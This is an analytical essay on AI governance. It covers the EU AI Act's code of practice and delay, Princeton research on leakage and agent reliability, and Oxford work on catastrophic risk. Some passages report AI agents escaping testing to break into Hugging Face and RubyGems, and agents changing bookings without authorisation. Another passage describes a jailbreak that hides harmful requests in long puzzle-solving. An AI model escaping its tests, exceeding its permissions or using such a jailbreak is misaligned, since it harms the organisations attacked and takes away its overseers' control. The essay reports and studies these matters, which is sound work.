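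Most of the chairs came from universities, but few came from law faculties. Alexander Peukert, a Frankfurt law professor, led the first group with the computer scientist Nuria Oliver. Yoshua Bengio, the Montreal machine learning researcher, led the group on technical mitigation. The AI Standards Hub lists Marta Ziosi of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative as a vice-chair for risk assessment. The choice of chairs made sense for a document about testing models, but it gave people who had spent years working on fundamental rights a smaller role.

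The chairs published a first draft of the code in November 2024. Participants could comment in meetings or send written comments within two weeks, and the European Commission's *Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* counts 354 written submissions on the first draft. The Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* reports that around 1,000 stakeholders were taking part by the third draft, in March 2025. Companies that make the models also had separate workshops with the chairs, and the AI Office promised to share the minutes with everyone else.

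*Opening statement by the Chairs and Vice-Chairs*, which introduces the second draft, describes the changes as clarifications, added detail and a better approach to proportionality. Later changes went further. The third draft had sixteen commitments on safety and security, and the final code has ten. The first two drafts included large-scale illegal discrimination among the systemic risks that developers had to examine. The third moved it to a list of risks to consider, and the final code names only four risks that every signatory must always assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Signatories must still look for other risks, including risks to fundamental rights, but they have much more discretion to decide whether there are any.

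This was a real loss for scholars who start from fundamental rights. A reasonable defense is that discrimination usually arises when somebody uses a model to hire or lend, and the Act's high-risk rules cover those uses. That defense holds only if those rules are in force.

Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups that monitor lobbying, also objected to the process, complaining in 2025 that the separate workshops gave the big model developers better access than everyone else. Randolph Barr, an executive at the security firm Cequence, complained in AI, Data & Analytics Network's *EU publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* that only a handful of large companies had had any input, which is hard to reconcile with the 354 submissions. The lobbying monitors' complaint is stronger, because a company that can explain its objection to the chair in person has an advantage over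 someone whose written comment is one of several hundred.

The chairs replied in general terms. With the second draft, they pointed to the short time available to work through the feedback. In their statement on the third, reproduced in Digital Watch's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, they promised to be as transparent as possible and said that more consultation was needed. This didn't answer the complaint about unequal access, though the chairs could fairly have added that the Act had set the May 2025 deadline.

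The final code appeared on 10 July. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, according to the Oxford initiative's newsletter (AIGI, 2025), while Meta refused. Oxford researchers had also compared the third draft's sixteen safety commitments with what leading companies said they were already doing. Such a comparison helps show that a code is feasible. Where the two match closely, though, the code mostly holds companies to their own earlier promises.

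### The Digital Omnibus

When the code came out, technology companies were pressing the Commission to delay the Act. The Commission said it would not do so for the time being, according to IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general-purpose AI code of practice*. Four months later, the Commission proposed a delay as part of a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus.

The AI part of the Digital Omnibus took effect on 27 July 2026, days before most of the duties for high-risk AI would have started. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), those duties now begin on 2 December 2027, or on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover. The delay includes the fundamental rights impact assessment, so no organization has yet had to carry one out under Article 27, and it is still unknown whether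 the narrow version works.

The main argument for delay was that the technical standards were late. Following a European standard is the simplest way for a developer to show that a high-risk system is accurate or robust enough. Without the standards, a small company would have had to guess what the law required, pay lawyers to check the guess and perhaps rebuild the product a year later. Bertelsmann Stiftung's *Simplifying European AI Regulation* covers the late standards and the case for postponement among many other possible changes. Yet the same project's 2025 policy brief of the same title found that the Act itself was not companies' main obstacle. Companies struggled more with overlapping EU laws, such as the Act and the rules on medical devices, which is a better argument for simplifying the rules than for postponing them.

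Academics opposed the delay mostly by signing letters that campaign groups had written. ECNL's *Open letter against attempts to delay or reopen the AI Act* (2025) had more than 50 signatories, including civil society organizations, experts and academics. The same text, which also appears as EDRi's *Open Joint Letter against the Delaying and Reopening of the AI Act* (2025), argues that Europe's real competitive advantage lies in putting consumers and fundamental rights first. That is a hopeful claim, and companies deciding where to build may not share it. EDRi's *Open Letter Safeguard AI Act* (2026) makes a stronger argument, that the Commission broke its own commitments on how to make law by presenting far-reaching changes as technical ones, without an impact assessment or adequate consultation.

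A more general worry is that the Act's rules will never settle. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *Testbed Europe* (2026) describes the Act as a space for "perpetual experimentation" and regulatory learning. The Omnibus fits this description well. It changed the timetable for the Act's central part before that part had applied, and the companies that had prepared on time benefited least.

### Does the Act cover a company's own tests?

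The Omnibus did not change the timetable for general-purpose models. Since 2 August 2026 the AI Office has been able to demand information and access from their developers, evaluate the models, and have them restricted, withdrawn or recalled. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The evaluation unit has 36 staff, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026).

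The first cases concern the summer's escapes from testing. OpenAI and Anthropic had both volunteered documents, but the AI Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). The requests cover security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. The Commission was still assessing the replies on 6 December, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). It could open formal proceedings that month, but *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic* (Faisal, 2026) notes that the decision may slip into January.

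The Commission has to show that the Act applies before it can fine anybody. Article 2(8) exempts "any research, testing or development activity" on a model before the developer places it on the market or puts it into service. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act very clearly doesn't cover testing, and that its drafters never imagined agents escaping from a test. The exemption doesn't extend to "testing in real world conditions", but the Act uses that phrase for a planned trial of a system's intended purpose outside the laboratory, which fits an accidental break-in poorly.

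Bot Mutiny quotes an unnamed Commission official who gave Euronews a different reading. The official said that the Commission won't enforce the Act during testing, but that the Act becomes enforceable once a model escapes and affects the EU market. The Commission compares this to a virus escaping from a lab. The comparison helps explain why a regulator would want this power, but it does less to establish a legal basis for it. The exemption ends when a company supplies a model or puts it to use, and causing damage in a market is not the same as supplying a model to it.

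*Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) sets out a better argument for the Commission, based on how companies use models they haven't released. "Placing on the market" means making a model available in the EU for the first time, and "making available" means supplying it for distribution or use in the course of a commercial activity, whether or not anyone pays. Neither definition requires an outside customer. Bird & Bird's *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice* explains that the Commission's guidelines count a model as placed on the market if a company uses it in internal processes that are essential to a product or service for others, or that affect people's rights in the EU. A developer that already uses an unreleased model for important internal work may therefore no longer qualify for the testing exemption.

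The developer could still invoke Article 2(6), which exempts models that exist solely for scientific research and development. To find the limits of that exemption, Pistillo draws on EU chemicals law, which separates small-scale science under controlled conditions from research aimed at a product. A model that researchers deliberately train to misbehave so they can study the misbehavior would probably count as science, but a model that helps make the next commercial model cheaper to train would not. Pistillo concedes that neither scale nor purpose gives a clean test, since scientific projects can be as large as the Large Hadron Collider and research with no commercial aim can later improve a product.

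This has practical consequences in the Hugging Face case. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) points out that OpenAI's technical report gives the broadest confirmed role in the break-in to an "internal-only research model". OpenAI has a good defense if its staff used that model only for experiments. The defense looks much weaker if the model also did everyday commercial work and some of that work reached the EU. The Commission can ask how the model was used, so its requests for information may matter more than they seem to.

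The Commission also made the broader argument to Soares that the duty to assess and reduce systemic risks lasts for a model's entire lifecycle, starting with its main training run. This is persuasive for a model that a developer later releases, because the developer can't sensibly wait until launch day to start managing risks, but less so for a model that never reaches the market, since the Act may never have covered it.

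Harshvardhan Pandit of Trinity College Dublin suggested to Soares that it would be more practical to check whether the companies kept the promises they made when they signed the Code of Practice, such as reassessing risks after a serious incident. But the code is a way of complying with the Act, so if a test falls outside the Act, breaking the code during that test probably carries no fine. Pandit also noted that a company ordered to restrict a model can say that it has already moved on to a different one.

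The same uncertainty affects which incidents regulators hear about. Bastians and Herbosch conclude in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (2026) that the Act required OpenAI to report the Hugging Face breach, but that similar incidents in future may not have to be reported. OpenAI told the AI Office about that breach, but did not report an escape in May that involved RubyGems, a library of public software. Soares writes that the Commission has acknowledged that the Act required OpenAI to report the escape too.

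University researchers have their own stake in where the AI Act's research exemption ends. *Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices* (2025) warns that academics who publish models and code with their papers on sites such as GitHub and Hugging Face may be liable under the Act, because its drafters did not account for this practice. A doctoral student who shares a model so others can check the results could then have duties that a company with a far more powerful model avoids by not releasing it.

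## Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy: testing claims about AI

Much of the best-known AI research at Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy consists of checking other people's results. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, its most prominent voices on AI, think somebody should test a claim about AI before a government bases a policy on it. They apply this standard both to the claim that software can identify future criminals and to the claim that AI will escape human control. They also argue that the pace of social change depends more on how quickly people and organizations adopt AI than on what AI can do.

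Testing is hard to object to in principle, but it takes time, and nobody can run a test on an event that hasn't happened yet. The claim about adoption is also a forecast, so by the center's own standard it needs testing.

### Data leakage

In 2020 Narayanan and the sociologist Matthew Salganik taught a Princeton seminar on the limits to prediction, which Kapoor took. According to Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, the seminar led the two computer scientists to examine research that uses a machine learning model's accuracy as evidence for a scientific claim. In such research, scientists train the model on part of the data and test it on the rest. If information about the test cases gets into the training, the model's score will be too high. *Introducing the REFORMS checklist for ML-based science* compares this error, called leakage, to giving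 away the answers before an exam. One model, for example, predicted high blood pressure partly from whether the patient was already taking drugs for it.

In *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2023) collected 22 reviews in which researchers had found leakage in their own fields. The reviews covered 17 fields and identified 294 affected papers (the 2022 preprint had counted 329). By May 2024, Kapoor and Narayanan's online list had grown to 648 papers in 30 fields. In law, one review found problems in 156 of 171 papers. We can't infer from these totals what share of research using machine learning is wrong, because Kapoor and Narayanan could count errors only where somebody had already looked. They present the figures as a lower bound, which seems right, since most of the reviewers had read only the papers, not the code.

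To see how much leakage can change a result, Kapoor and Narayanan re-analyzed research on predicting civil wars. Their search turned up 124 papers, of which 12 focused on prediction, kept separate test data and shared all their code and data. Four of the 12 claimed that complex machine learning models beat logistic regression, a decades-old statistical method. Kapoor and Narayanan found errors in all four and in none of the other eight. One team had filled in missing values using the training and test data together, and another had used inputs that stood in for the outcome.

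Such papers often report an AUC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen case where war broke out above a randomly chosen case where it didn't. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. After Kapoor and Narayanan corrected the errors, the complex models did no better than logistic regression in three of the papers. In the fourth, the complex models' advantage in AUC fell from 0.14 to 0.01. All four papers appeared in leading journals of political science or international relations.

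Four papers are a small sample, but it makes sense that the errors were in the papers with exciting claims, since a researcher whose model does surprisingly well has less reason to look for a mistake. The re-analysis also found a more ordinary problem in nine of the 12 papers, which gave no measure of uncertainty when they compared models. One reported an AUC of 0.85 from test data with only 11 outbreaks of civil war. That score's 95% confidence interval is 0.66 to 0.95, so the model could be anything from mediocre to excellent.

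As a remedy, Kapoor and Narayanan wrote 21 questions for researchers to answer about their data and models. A wider group later published Princeton University's *REFORMS*, which presents reporting standards for all fields. Researchers can fill in either form wrongly, so someone still has to be able to run the code.

Leakage also affects products. Epic, whose software keeps patient records for many American hospitals, sold a tool that warned doctors of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic had reported AUCs of 0.76 to 0.83. Wong and colleagues tested the tool on 38,455 hospital stays in Michigan and measured an AUC of 0.63 (*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, 2021). The tool missed 1,709 of the 2,552 stays in which patients developed sepsis, or 67%. It raised an alert in 6,971 stays, but only 843 of those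 involved sepsis, so about seven alerts in eight were false. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so it did best where a doctor already suspected an infection.

### *AI as Normal Technology*

Narayanan and Kapoor used the sepsis tool as an example in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay that the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University published in April 2025. They use "normal" to mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which changed societies enormously, but over decades and under human control. Some readers misunderstood the word, and the pair wrote in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that the title would ideally have been "AI as Technology".

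Their argument starts by separating the invention of a method, such as the large language model, from the development of products that use it and from people's decisions to adopt those products. These stages move at different speeds. Electricity had little visible effect on productivity for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station, because factories gained little from it until their owners redesigned buildings and jobs around it. On this view, AI methods can advance suddenly without suddenly changing the economy.

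One objection is that AI is spreading faster than electricity did. About 40% of American adults were using generative AI within two years of the first mass-market product, whereas only 20% had adopted personal computers after three. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that this comparison ignores how much people use the technology, and they cite an estimate that generative AI accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours in 2024. They add that a computer cost far more than a chatbot. Their point about hours is good, but the one about price is weaker, because low cost is one of the main reasons to expect AI to spread faster than earlier technologies.

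Radiology fits their theory well so far. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of machine learning, said that people should stop training radiologists. According to Prospect magazine, the Mayo Clinic now uses more than 250 AI models, most of them in radiology, and has 55% more radiologists than it did in 2016.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption to be slowest where mistakes have serious consequences. The program AlphaZero reached superhuman skill at chess in a few hours by playing against itself, but self-driving cars took more than two decades because developers can't let a car learn by crashing. Companies that hurried often did worse than their competitors. Cruise, which was more aggressive than its rival Waymo, had a worse safety record, lost its license and fell behind.

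The sepsis tool is an awkward example of safety concerns slowing adoption. Hundreds of American hospitals were already using it when Wong and colleagues published their test, so the slowdown came late. Doctors can also consult a chatbot without their hospital buying anything.

A harder objection is that some AI systems can do damage before anyone has adopted them. In the essay, Narayanan and Kapoor treat AI's risks as arising mainly from deployment, not development. They expect a system that badly misreads its instructions to fail at minor jobs long before anyone gives it an important one. But the OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were still in testing, so no customer could have decided against using them. Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that hardened networks and other ordinary security measures work against a misbehaving system as they do against human attackers, whether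 or not anyone has adopted the system. Still, slow adoption offers less protection than the essay suggests.

The essay next separates intelligence from power, which it defines as the ability to change one's environment. Modern humans have much the same brains as their distant ancestors but are far more powerful because they have better tools. An AI system becomes dangerous by gaining power, and a more capable system doesn't gain power automatically. According to Narayanan and Kapoor, people who worry about superintelligence (AI far more capable than humans) doubt that anyone can keep power from such systems, so they focus on giving the systems the right goals. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather withhold the power, using safeguards such as audits, monitoring, automatic shutoffs and the security principle of least privilege, which gives a program access only to what it needs.

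They also doubt that AI can greatly outperform people using AI. To their credit, they draw two testable predictions from this: AI won't do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

Critics of this position often point to AI that does AI research. If each generation of systems builds a better one, capability could grow faster than anyone can design new controls. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that this is possible, but they think automation is more likely to increase gradually, since developers already rely heavily on AI. They also argue that even unlimited progress in methods would have to go through the slow stages of product development and adoption. This argument is persuasive for medicine or law, but less so for AI companies, which can adopt a new research tool on the day they build it.

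They advise putting resilience ahead of nonproliferation, their term for limits on who may have powerful AI, such as licenses, export controls and bans on models that anyone can download. They argue that the necessary knowledge is already widespread and that the cost of training a given model keeps falling, so enforcement would have to become ever more intrusive. If the limits failed, a society that had relied on them would have few other defenses. A model asked to write a persuasive email can't detect whether the purpose is marketing or fraud, but a spam filter can catch the fraudulent email whether a person or a model wrote it.

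They concede that some of this advice is risky. Encouraging open models should help if AI is a normal technology, but it could make a superintelligent system harder to control. They therefore recommend such measures cautiously and want governments to be ready to change policy. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, they acknowledge that many readers agree with them about economics but not about safety. They reply that governments that don't invest heavily in resilience will have to take more onerous and less effective measures later.

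According to Jotwell, an online journal that reviews legal scholarship, the pair say that new AI safety laws would be premature. That fairly describes their view of licensing, but the essay also supports transparency requirements, incident reporting and whistleblower protections, which generally need legislation.

### Common ground with *AI 2027*

*AI 2027*, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and others, also came out in April 2025. In it, AI automates AI research and far surpasses humans within a few years. The two groups looked for points of agreement and published them in Asterisk magazine that November as *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*.

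They agreed that AI would be a normal technology until the arrival of "strong AGI", roughly AI that can do any intellectual work a person can. They also agreed that strong AGI would not be a normal technology if it arrived soon. This is close to agreement on definitions, but they still disagreed about timing.

Both groups also thought that alignment was unsolved and that AI should not control critical systems. Both supported transparency, audits and more government capacity to follow what AI companies are doing. They also wanted governments to watch for an "intelligence explosion", a rapid cycle of AI self-improvement, happening secretly inside a company. A government could therefore do a lot without first deciding which group is right about the future. The essay also predicted that AI would soon score almost perfectly on most existing benchmarks, though it might still fail at mundane tasks.

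### Testing agents

Whether people can safely hand work to an agent depends on more than its average score. An agent that gets nine customers in ten right is manageable if you know which customers it will get wrong, but much less manageable if it fails at random. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) adapted ideas from aviation and nuclear power to measure this difference. They tested 15 models from early 2024 to mid-2026 on GAIA, which has 165 tasks for a general assistant, and on 26 airline customer service tasks from τ-bench. They dropped 24 other airline tasks that contained errors such as wrong answer keys.

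Each model tried each task five times. For one of the group's twelve measures, outcome consistency, let p be the share of attempts at a task that succeed. The score for the task is (2p − 1)², and the model's score is the average over all tasks. Five successes in five attempts score 1, four score 0.36 and three score only 0.04. Five failures also score 1, because the group wanted to measure reliability separately from ability. (Readers had spotted a mistake in this calculation in an earlier version of the paper, and the group thanked them by name.)

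Overall reliability improved only a little over two years of new models, with moderate gains on the airline tasks and almost none on GAIA. Models often failed at tasks they had completed on another attempt, and many still did worse when the researchers merely reworded the instructions. But newer models were noticeably better at estimating how likely they were to have succeeded, and they broke far fewer rules, such as the rule against changing a booking without authorization.

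The group left rule-breaking out of the overall score because it thought an average would hide rare disasters. That is sensible, but rule-breaking is one of the areas in which models improved most, so the overall score makes progress look slower than the full set of measures does.

Researchers from the center have also tested whether AI agents can do AI research. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, part of the CRUX project on open-ended evaluation, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. For each question, an agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 worth of model use and extra computing power for experiments. The researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed the agents' papers. They scored one 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6, both clear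 rejections.

The agents did all of the programming without help but showed poor judgment. They came up with hypotheses much like those of the human researchers, then rejected them after tests on small or artificial datasets. Both agents abandoned their most ambitious goals within ten hours and finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. AI reviewers criticized the drafts through dozens of revisions, often for the same faults the human reviewers later found, and the agents responded mainly by adding caveats. When the group repeated one of the tests with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the model made nearly all the same mistakes.

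Two papers is a very small sample, and the reviewers weren't neutral. They knew that an AI had written the papers, and each had spent months answering the same question in a different way. But bias is unlikely to explain the result, because the scores were so low and the agents also failed to produce a draft that the AI reviewers would accept.

Within months, *TasteVal* (Jaffe, Sherburn and colleagues, 2026) provided contrary evidence. It tested whether models can choose good experiments. On eight open-ended AI research tasks, the model being tested designed the experiments and drew the conclusions, while a fixed coding agent did the programming. Claude Opus 5.5 used experimental computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best attempt on each task by any of 24 human experts. Models' efficiency on this measure had doubled about every three months since December 2025. Kokotajlo and Lifland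 helped design the test, but that is no better a reason to dismiss it than Kapoor and Narayanan's involvement is to dismiss CRUX. Coefficient Giving funded both *TasteVal* and the Princeton work on reliability.

*TasteVal* measures something close to the judgment that the CRUX agents lacked, and it tested a newer model, but it covers less of the research process. The CRUX agents had to manage several days of work, notice when an approach had failed, and write a paper that an expert would find worth publishing.

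AI has meanwhile solved famous open problems. In October 2026, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus (OpenAI, *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*). In November, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song published a fast algorithm for finding the cheapest way to connect a network. In *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson quotes them as saying that AI generated the main ideas.

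These results show that a model can find an idea that experts missed for decades, which makes it hard to attribute the CRUX failures to a general lack of creativity. But the researchers who posed these problems stated them precisely, and other people or software can check a proof line by line. The CRUX agents had to decide for themselves what would count as a good answer, and no software could check whether they had found one.

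So CRUX is good evidence about Opus 4.8 and fairly weak evidence about the models available by the end of that year. Kirgis and colleagues plan to test more papers with newer models. If the agents succeed, the case for slow change will depend more on adoption outside the AI industry.

### From *AI Snake Oil* to STABL

Kapoor and Narayanan's 2024 book, *AI Snake Oil*, mainly criticizes products marketed as predicting what people will do, such as commit a crime or succeed in a job. Their newsletter had the same name until they renamed it after the 2025 essay.

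In November 2026 they announced a nonprofit research organization, the Societal Transformation and AI Bottlenecks Lab (STABL), with Rishi Bommasani of Stanford. Bommasani had already worked with Narayanan on a 2025 *Science* article about evidence-based AI policy, and with Kapoor on an index of how much AI developers disclose.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) set out four theses. They consider advanced AI a transformative technology that could benefit society broadly. They think the speed of human and organizational change will limit its effects more than progress in capabilities will. They value existing institutions as a source of stability but want serious reforms. They favor many kinds of defense against AI's risks, with resilience at the center and alignment as only one part.

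Kapoor and colleagues illustrate the approach with medicine. Some people expect superintelligence to cure nearly every disease quickly. Skeptics answer that new drugs would still need years of clinical trials. Kapoor and colleagues agree, but they go on to ask whether simulations or better regulation could make testing faster. This is more constructive than just pointing out the obstacle. It also implies that such obstacles may not last, which makes the prediction of decades of gradual change less secure.

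The authors' emphasis has changed a good deal since *AI Snake Oil*, which warned mostly about AI that didn't work. STABL expects capabilities to keep improving quickly. The 2025 essay called the speed of progress in AI methods "not directly relevant" to AI's impact on society, but STABL's first research question is how to measure progress toward AI that improves itself, because its founders want early warning of what such AI could do.

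They also sound more worried about society's defenses. In *AI as Normal Technology*, his slides for the World Bank, Narayanan wrote that we have work to do to prepare for catastrophic risks but are "on track". The STABL announcement calls resilience the most neglected defense. Narayanan may have changed his mind, but a new organization also has a reason to stress that its subject is neglected.

They still believe that people and organizations will set the pace. To support their doubts about self-improving AI, they now describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones, citing CRUX. But the results of *TasteVal*, which had appeared the month before, suggest that the gap is narrowing, at least in choosing experiments.

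## Oxford's governance programs: preparing for catastrophic risks from advanced AI

Researchers in Oxford's governance programs think that conclusive tests for the worst dangers from AI may come too late to be useful, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor want claims about AI tested before governments act on them. The Oxford researchers argue that AI may become powerful enough to cause a catastrophe, that the damage could be irreversible, and that competition makes companies and governments less careful. They conclude that people should design the institutions that will control advanced AI before the danger is clear.

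The political scientist Allan Dafoe set out most of this argument in *AI Governance* (2018), a research agenda he wrote at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. There are serious objections to every step of the argument.

### The case for acting early

Dafoe describes four routes to catastrophe. Surveillance, lie detection and autonomous weapons could let a small elite hold power indefinitely. A sudden military advantage could tempt a great power into a preventive war, possibly a nuclear one. Developers could build a system that is far more capable than people and has goals that don't match human values. Even if the world avoids all three, competition could push everyone to keep giving up things they value for power and wealth. Critics mostly attack the third route, the only one that depends on a machine escaping human control.

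The obvious weakness is the forecasting. Dafoe cited a survey in which the median AI researcher saw roughly a 10% chance that AI would outperform people at every task within a decade, and 25% within two, but he warned in a footnote that these researchers had no proven skill at forecasting. In slides for a talk called *Governing the AI Revolution*, he replied that paying attention to a risk doesn't mean believing it is probable, only that attention might reduce it. That answers the charge of alarmism, but a government deciding how much to spend still needs some idea of the odds. The premise is easier to accept now than in 2018, when no AI system could have broken into a company's network by itself, as OpenAI's did in July 2026, though a break-in is far less serious than a catastrophe.

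Irreversibility matters because most regulation works by trial and error. Officials write a rule, see what goes wrong and amend it, which they can't do after human extinction and might not be able to do under a dictatorship with automated police. But this argument can justify almost any precaution against almost any disaster, however unlikely. Some precautions are also hard to undo, and the dictator whom Dafoe fears would gain a lot by taking over an agency with power over all advanced computing. The best reply is to favor measures that have few drawbacks if the danger never arrives, though that rules out some of the measures that would help most if it does.

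Dafoe cites a simple model that Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman built in 2013 to show how competition between AI teams weakens caution. Each team has a capability c and chooses a level of precaution s between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest c − s wins, and its system then causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. Suppose the leader is 0.3 ahead of a rival that takes no precautions. The leader can raise s to just under 0.3 and still win, which leaves about a 70% chance of disaster. With a lead of 0.9, the chance would be about 10%.

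The model assumes that safety costs speed and that the winner takes everything. Neither held for Cruise, which took more risks than Waymo with its self-driving cars and lost. Dafoe considers it an open question whether close races are more dangerous, and he cites another model in which the race is most intense when the competitors are far apart. Still, Cruise bore the costs of its accidents, whereas no company could cover the damage from a catastrophe, so the market is likely to punish small, visible failures much better than rare, enormous ones. The comparison with cars therefore probably understates the problem.

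Finally, Dafoe wants to build the right principles into institutions early, while the stakes are relatively low. An early outline of his questions, in CISAC's *Governing the AI Revolution*, warns of an "unknown, but plausibly impending, deadline." The objection is that people who can't yet see a danger will regulate the wrong thing. In aviation, a favorite precedent at Oxford, people had been dying for decades before governments founded the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) in 1944. Governments negotiated its founding treaty in about a month, which suggests that they can create institutions quickly once they want them. This is a better argument for preparing drafts and training staff early than for settling the rules early.

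### Dafoe's research agenda

Dafoe describes a scenario in which an AI lab expects a big push to give it superhuman abilities in areas such as hacking, persuasion or AI research within 6 to 24 months. In the scenario, nobody knows which abilities will come first or how to build them safely. He asks what the lab should do and what governments should already have in place. He defines the AI governance problem as preparing for this scenario and for the other high-stakes consequences of advanced AI.

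He sorts the research into three clusters and compares them to parts of building a city. Research on the technical landscape, like studying the price and strength of steel, covers how fast AI will progress, what that progress depends on, and whether outsiders could tell a safe system from an unsafe one. Research on AI politics covers the competing motives of companies, governments and the public, which are like those of a city's developers, residents and businesses. Research on ideal governance, like a city's master plan, has to describe what people would build if they could cooperate.

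Much of the later Oxford work answers questions on this list, including how to avoid a race, how countries without leading AI companies will respond, and who could verify an agreement. The agenda also influenced who worked on these questions. Dafoe wrote for people who prioritize extreme risks, many of them in the effective altruism movement, which tries to work out how to do the most good. He thanked Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic, and Robert Trager, who now runs Oxford's current program. Dafoe's *GovAI Annual Report 2018* lists Open Philanthropy and the Future of Life Institute among the funders.

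Dafoe wrote that focusing on extreme risks didn't necessarily imply that they were likely, or even the most important. The agenda includes autonomous weapons and political influence campaigns partly as "lite" versions of larger problems to come. People whose governments already use such tools against them could reasonably object to that description.

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) lists Dafoe at Google DeepMind. His governance group had left Oxford by then, before the Future of Humanity Institute closed.

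### The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative took up many of these questions under Trager and Maike Osborne. Its international workstream covers how to share AI's benefits, reduce its risks and prevent war, according to the initiative's *International AI Governance* page. Marta Ziosi leads another on best practices, such as risk management and technical standards. A third studies social impacts, and the legal researcher Nicholas Caputo has started one on how to build institutions.

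AIGI's staff are an unusual mix for a policy program. In autumn 2025 it announced two new postdoctoral researchers, one with a doctorate on random graphs and the other on quantum networks. Fazl Barez, the technical director, studies the inner workings of models and teaches a course on alignment in the engineering department. In 2026 the initiative advertised a program to teach social scientists about AI.

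Shared projects are the best sign that these people work together. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) has authors from 17 institutions, including a statistician at Toronto and an Oxford doctoral student who studies how regulators form judgments about AI risk. A document on risk management requires both kinds of expertise, to measure the danger and to explain why a particular level of it is acceptable.

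Some of the technical work is directly relevant to what regulators can trust. Oxford researchers got reasoning models to answer harmful requests by embedding the requests in long stretches of harmless puzzle-solving. The attack worked 94% of the time on Claude 4 Sonnet and 99% on Gemini 2.5 Pro. In an article listed by the Oxford Martin School, Osborne and Barez argue that existing instruments can't determine whether AI is escaping human control, and that better ones are a realistic way to restrain both AI and the companies that own it. Their position is closer to Princeton's than the two programs' reputations suggest.

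### Certifying countries instead of companies

In *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023), researchers from Oxford and elsewhere proposed an International AI Organization. It would set minimum standards for civilian AI, check whether each country's regulator had adopted and could enforce them, and certify the country as a whole. National regulators would deal with the companies.

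Trade would give uncertified countries a reason to regulate. Suppose a carmaker wants to export cars whose voice assistant runs on a model from an uncertified country. Every certified country would refuse the cars, so the carmaker would have to change its supplier and the uncertified country would lose the business. Certified countries could also refuse to sell advanced chips to uncertified ones.

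International agreements often fail because punishing violators is a burden that each government would rather leave to others. Trager and colleagues suggest making these trade restrictions a condition of certification. A government unwilling to punish violators would then have to change its own law and risk losing its certificate. They admit that this stricter version would be harder to launch, and that one large market's departure could start a chain of withdrawals.

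Aviation already works somewhat like this. ICAO audits how well each country oversees its airlines but can't ground a plane. The US Federal Aviation Administration can, and it may bar a country's airlines from flying to the United States if it finds that the country falls short of ICAO's standards. Shipping and anti-money-laundering rules have similar arrangements.

For AI, countries would license the development and release of large models, the companies that train them, and data centers with more than about 1,000 specialized chips. The suggested threshold for a large model was 10²⁴ training operations. By a common rule of thumb, training compute is six times the number of parameters (the adjustable values in a model) times the number of tokens (pieces of text) in its training data. A model with 100 billion parameters and 2 trillion tokens would need 6 × 10¹¹ × 2 × 10¹² = 1.2 × 10²⁴ operations,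 just over the threshold. The EU's AI Act later set its threshold for the most demanding duties ten times higher.

Trager and colleagues propose certifying countries, rather than sending international inspectors to companies, mainly to protect secrets. An international inspector who learns how a leading lab trains its models could pass the method to a rival state, so a national regulator would inspect the lab instead. But the people who write the standards may need the same secrets. If a new method cuts the computing needed by a factor of ten, the 10²⁴ threshold becomes too high, and the country that knows this has good reason to keep quiet. Trager and colleagues think confidential briefings would help but wouldn't fully solve the problem.

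Trager and colleagues also discuss whether the import bans would be legal. They expect well-designed controls to pass review by World Trade Organization panels, provided the controls reduce the risk. These panels weigh how important a measure's aim is, how much the measure contributes to that aim, how much it restricts trade, and whether a milder alternative is available.

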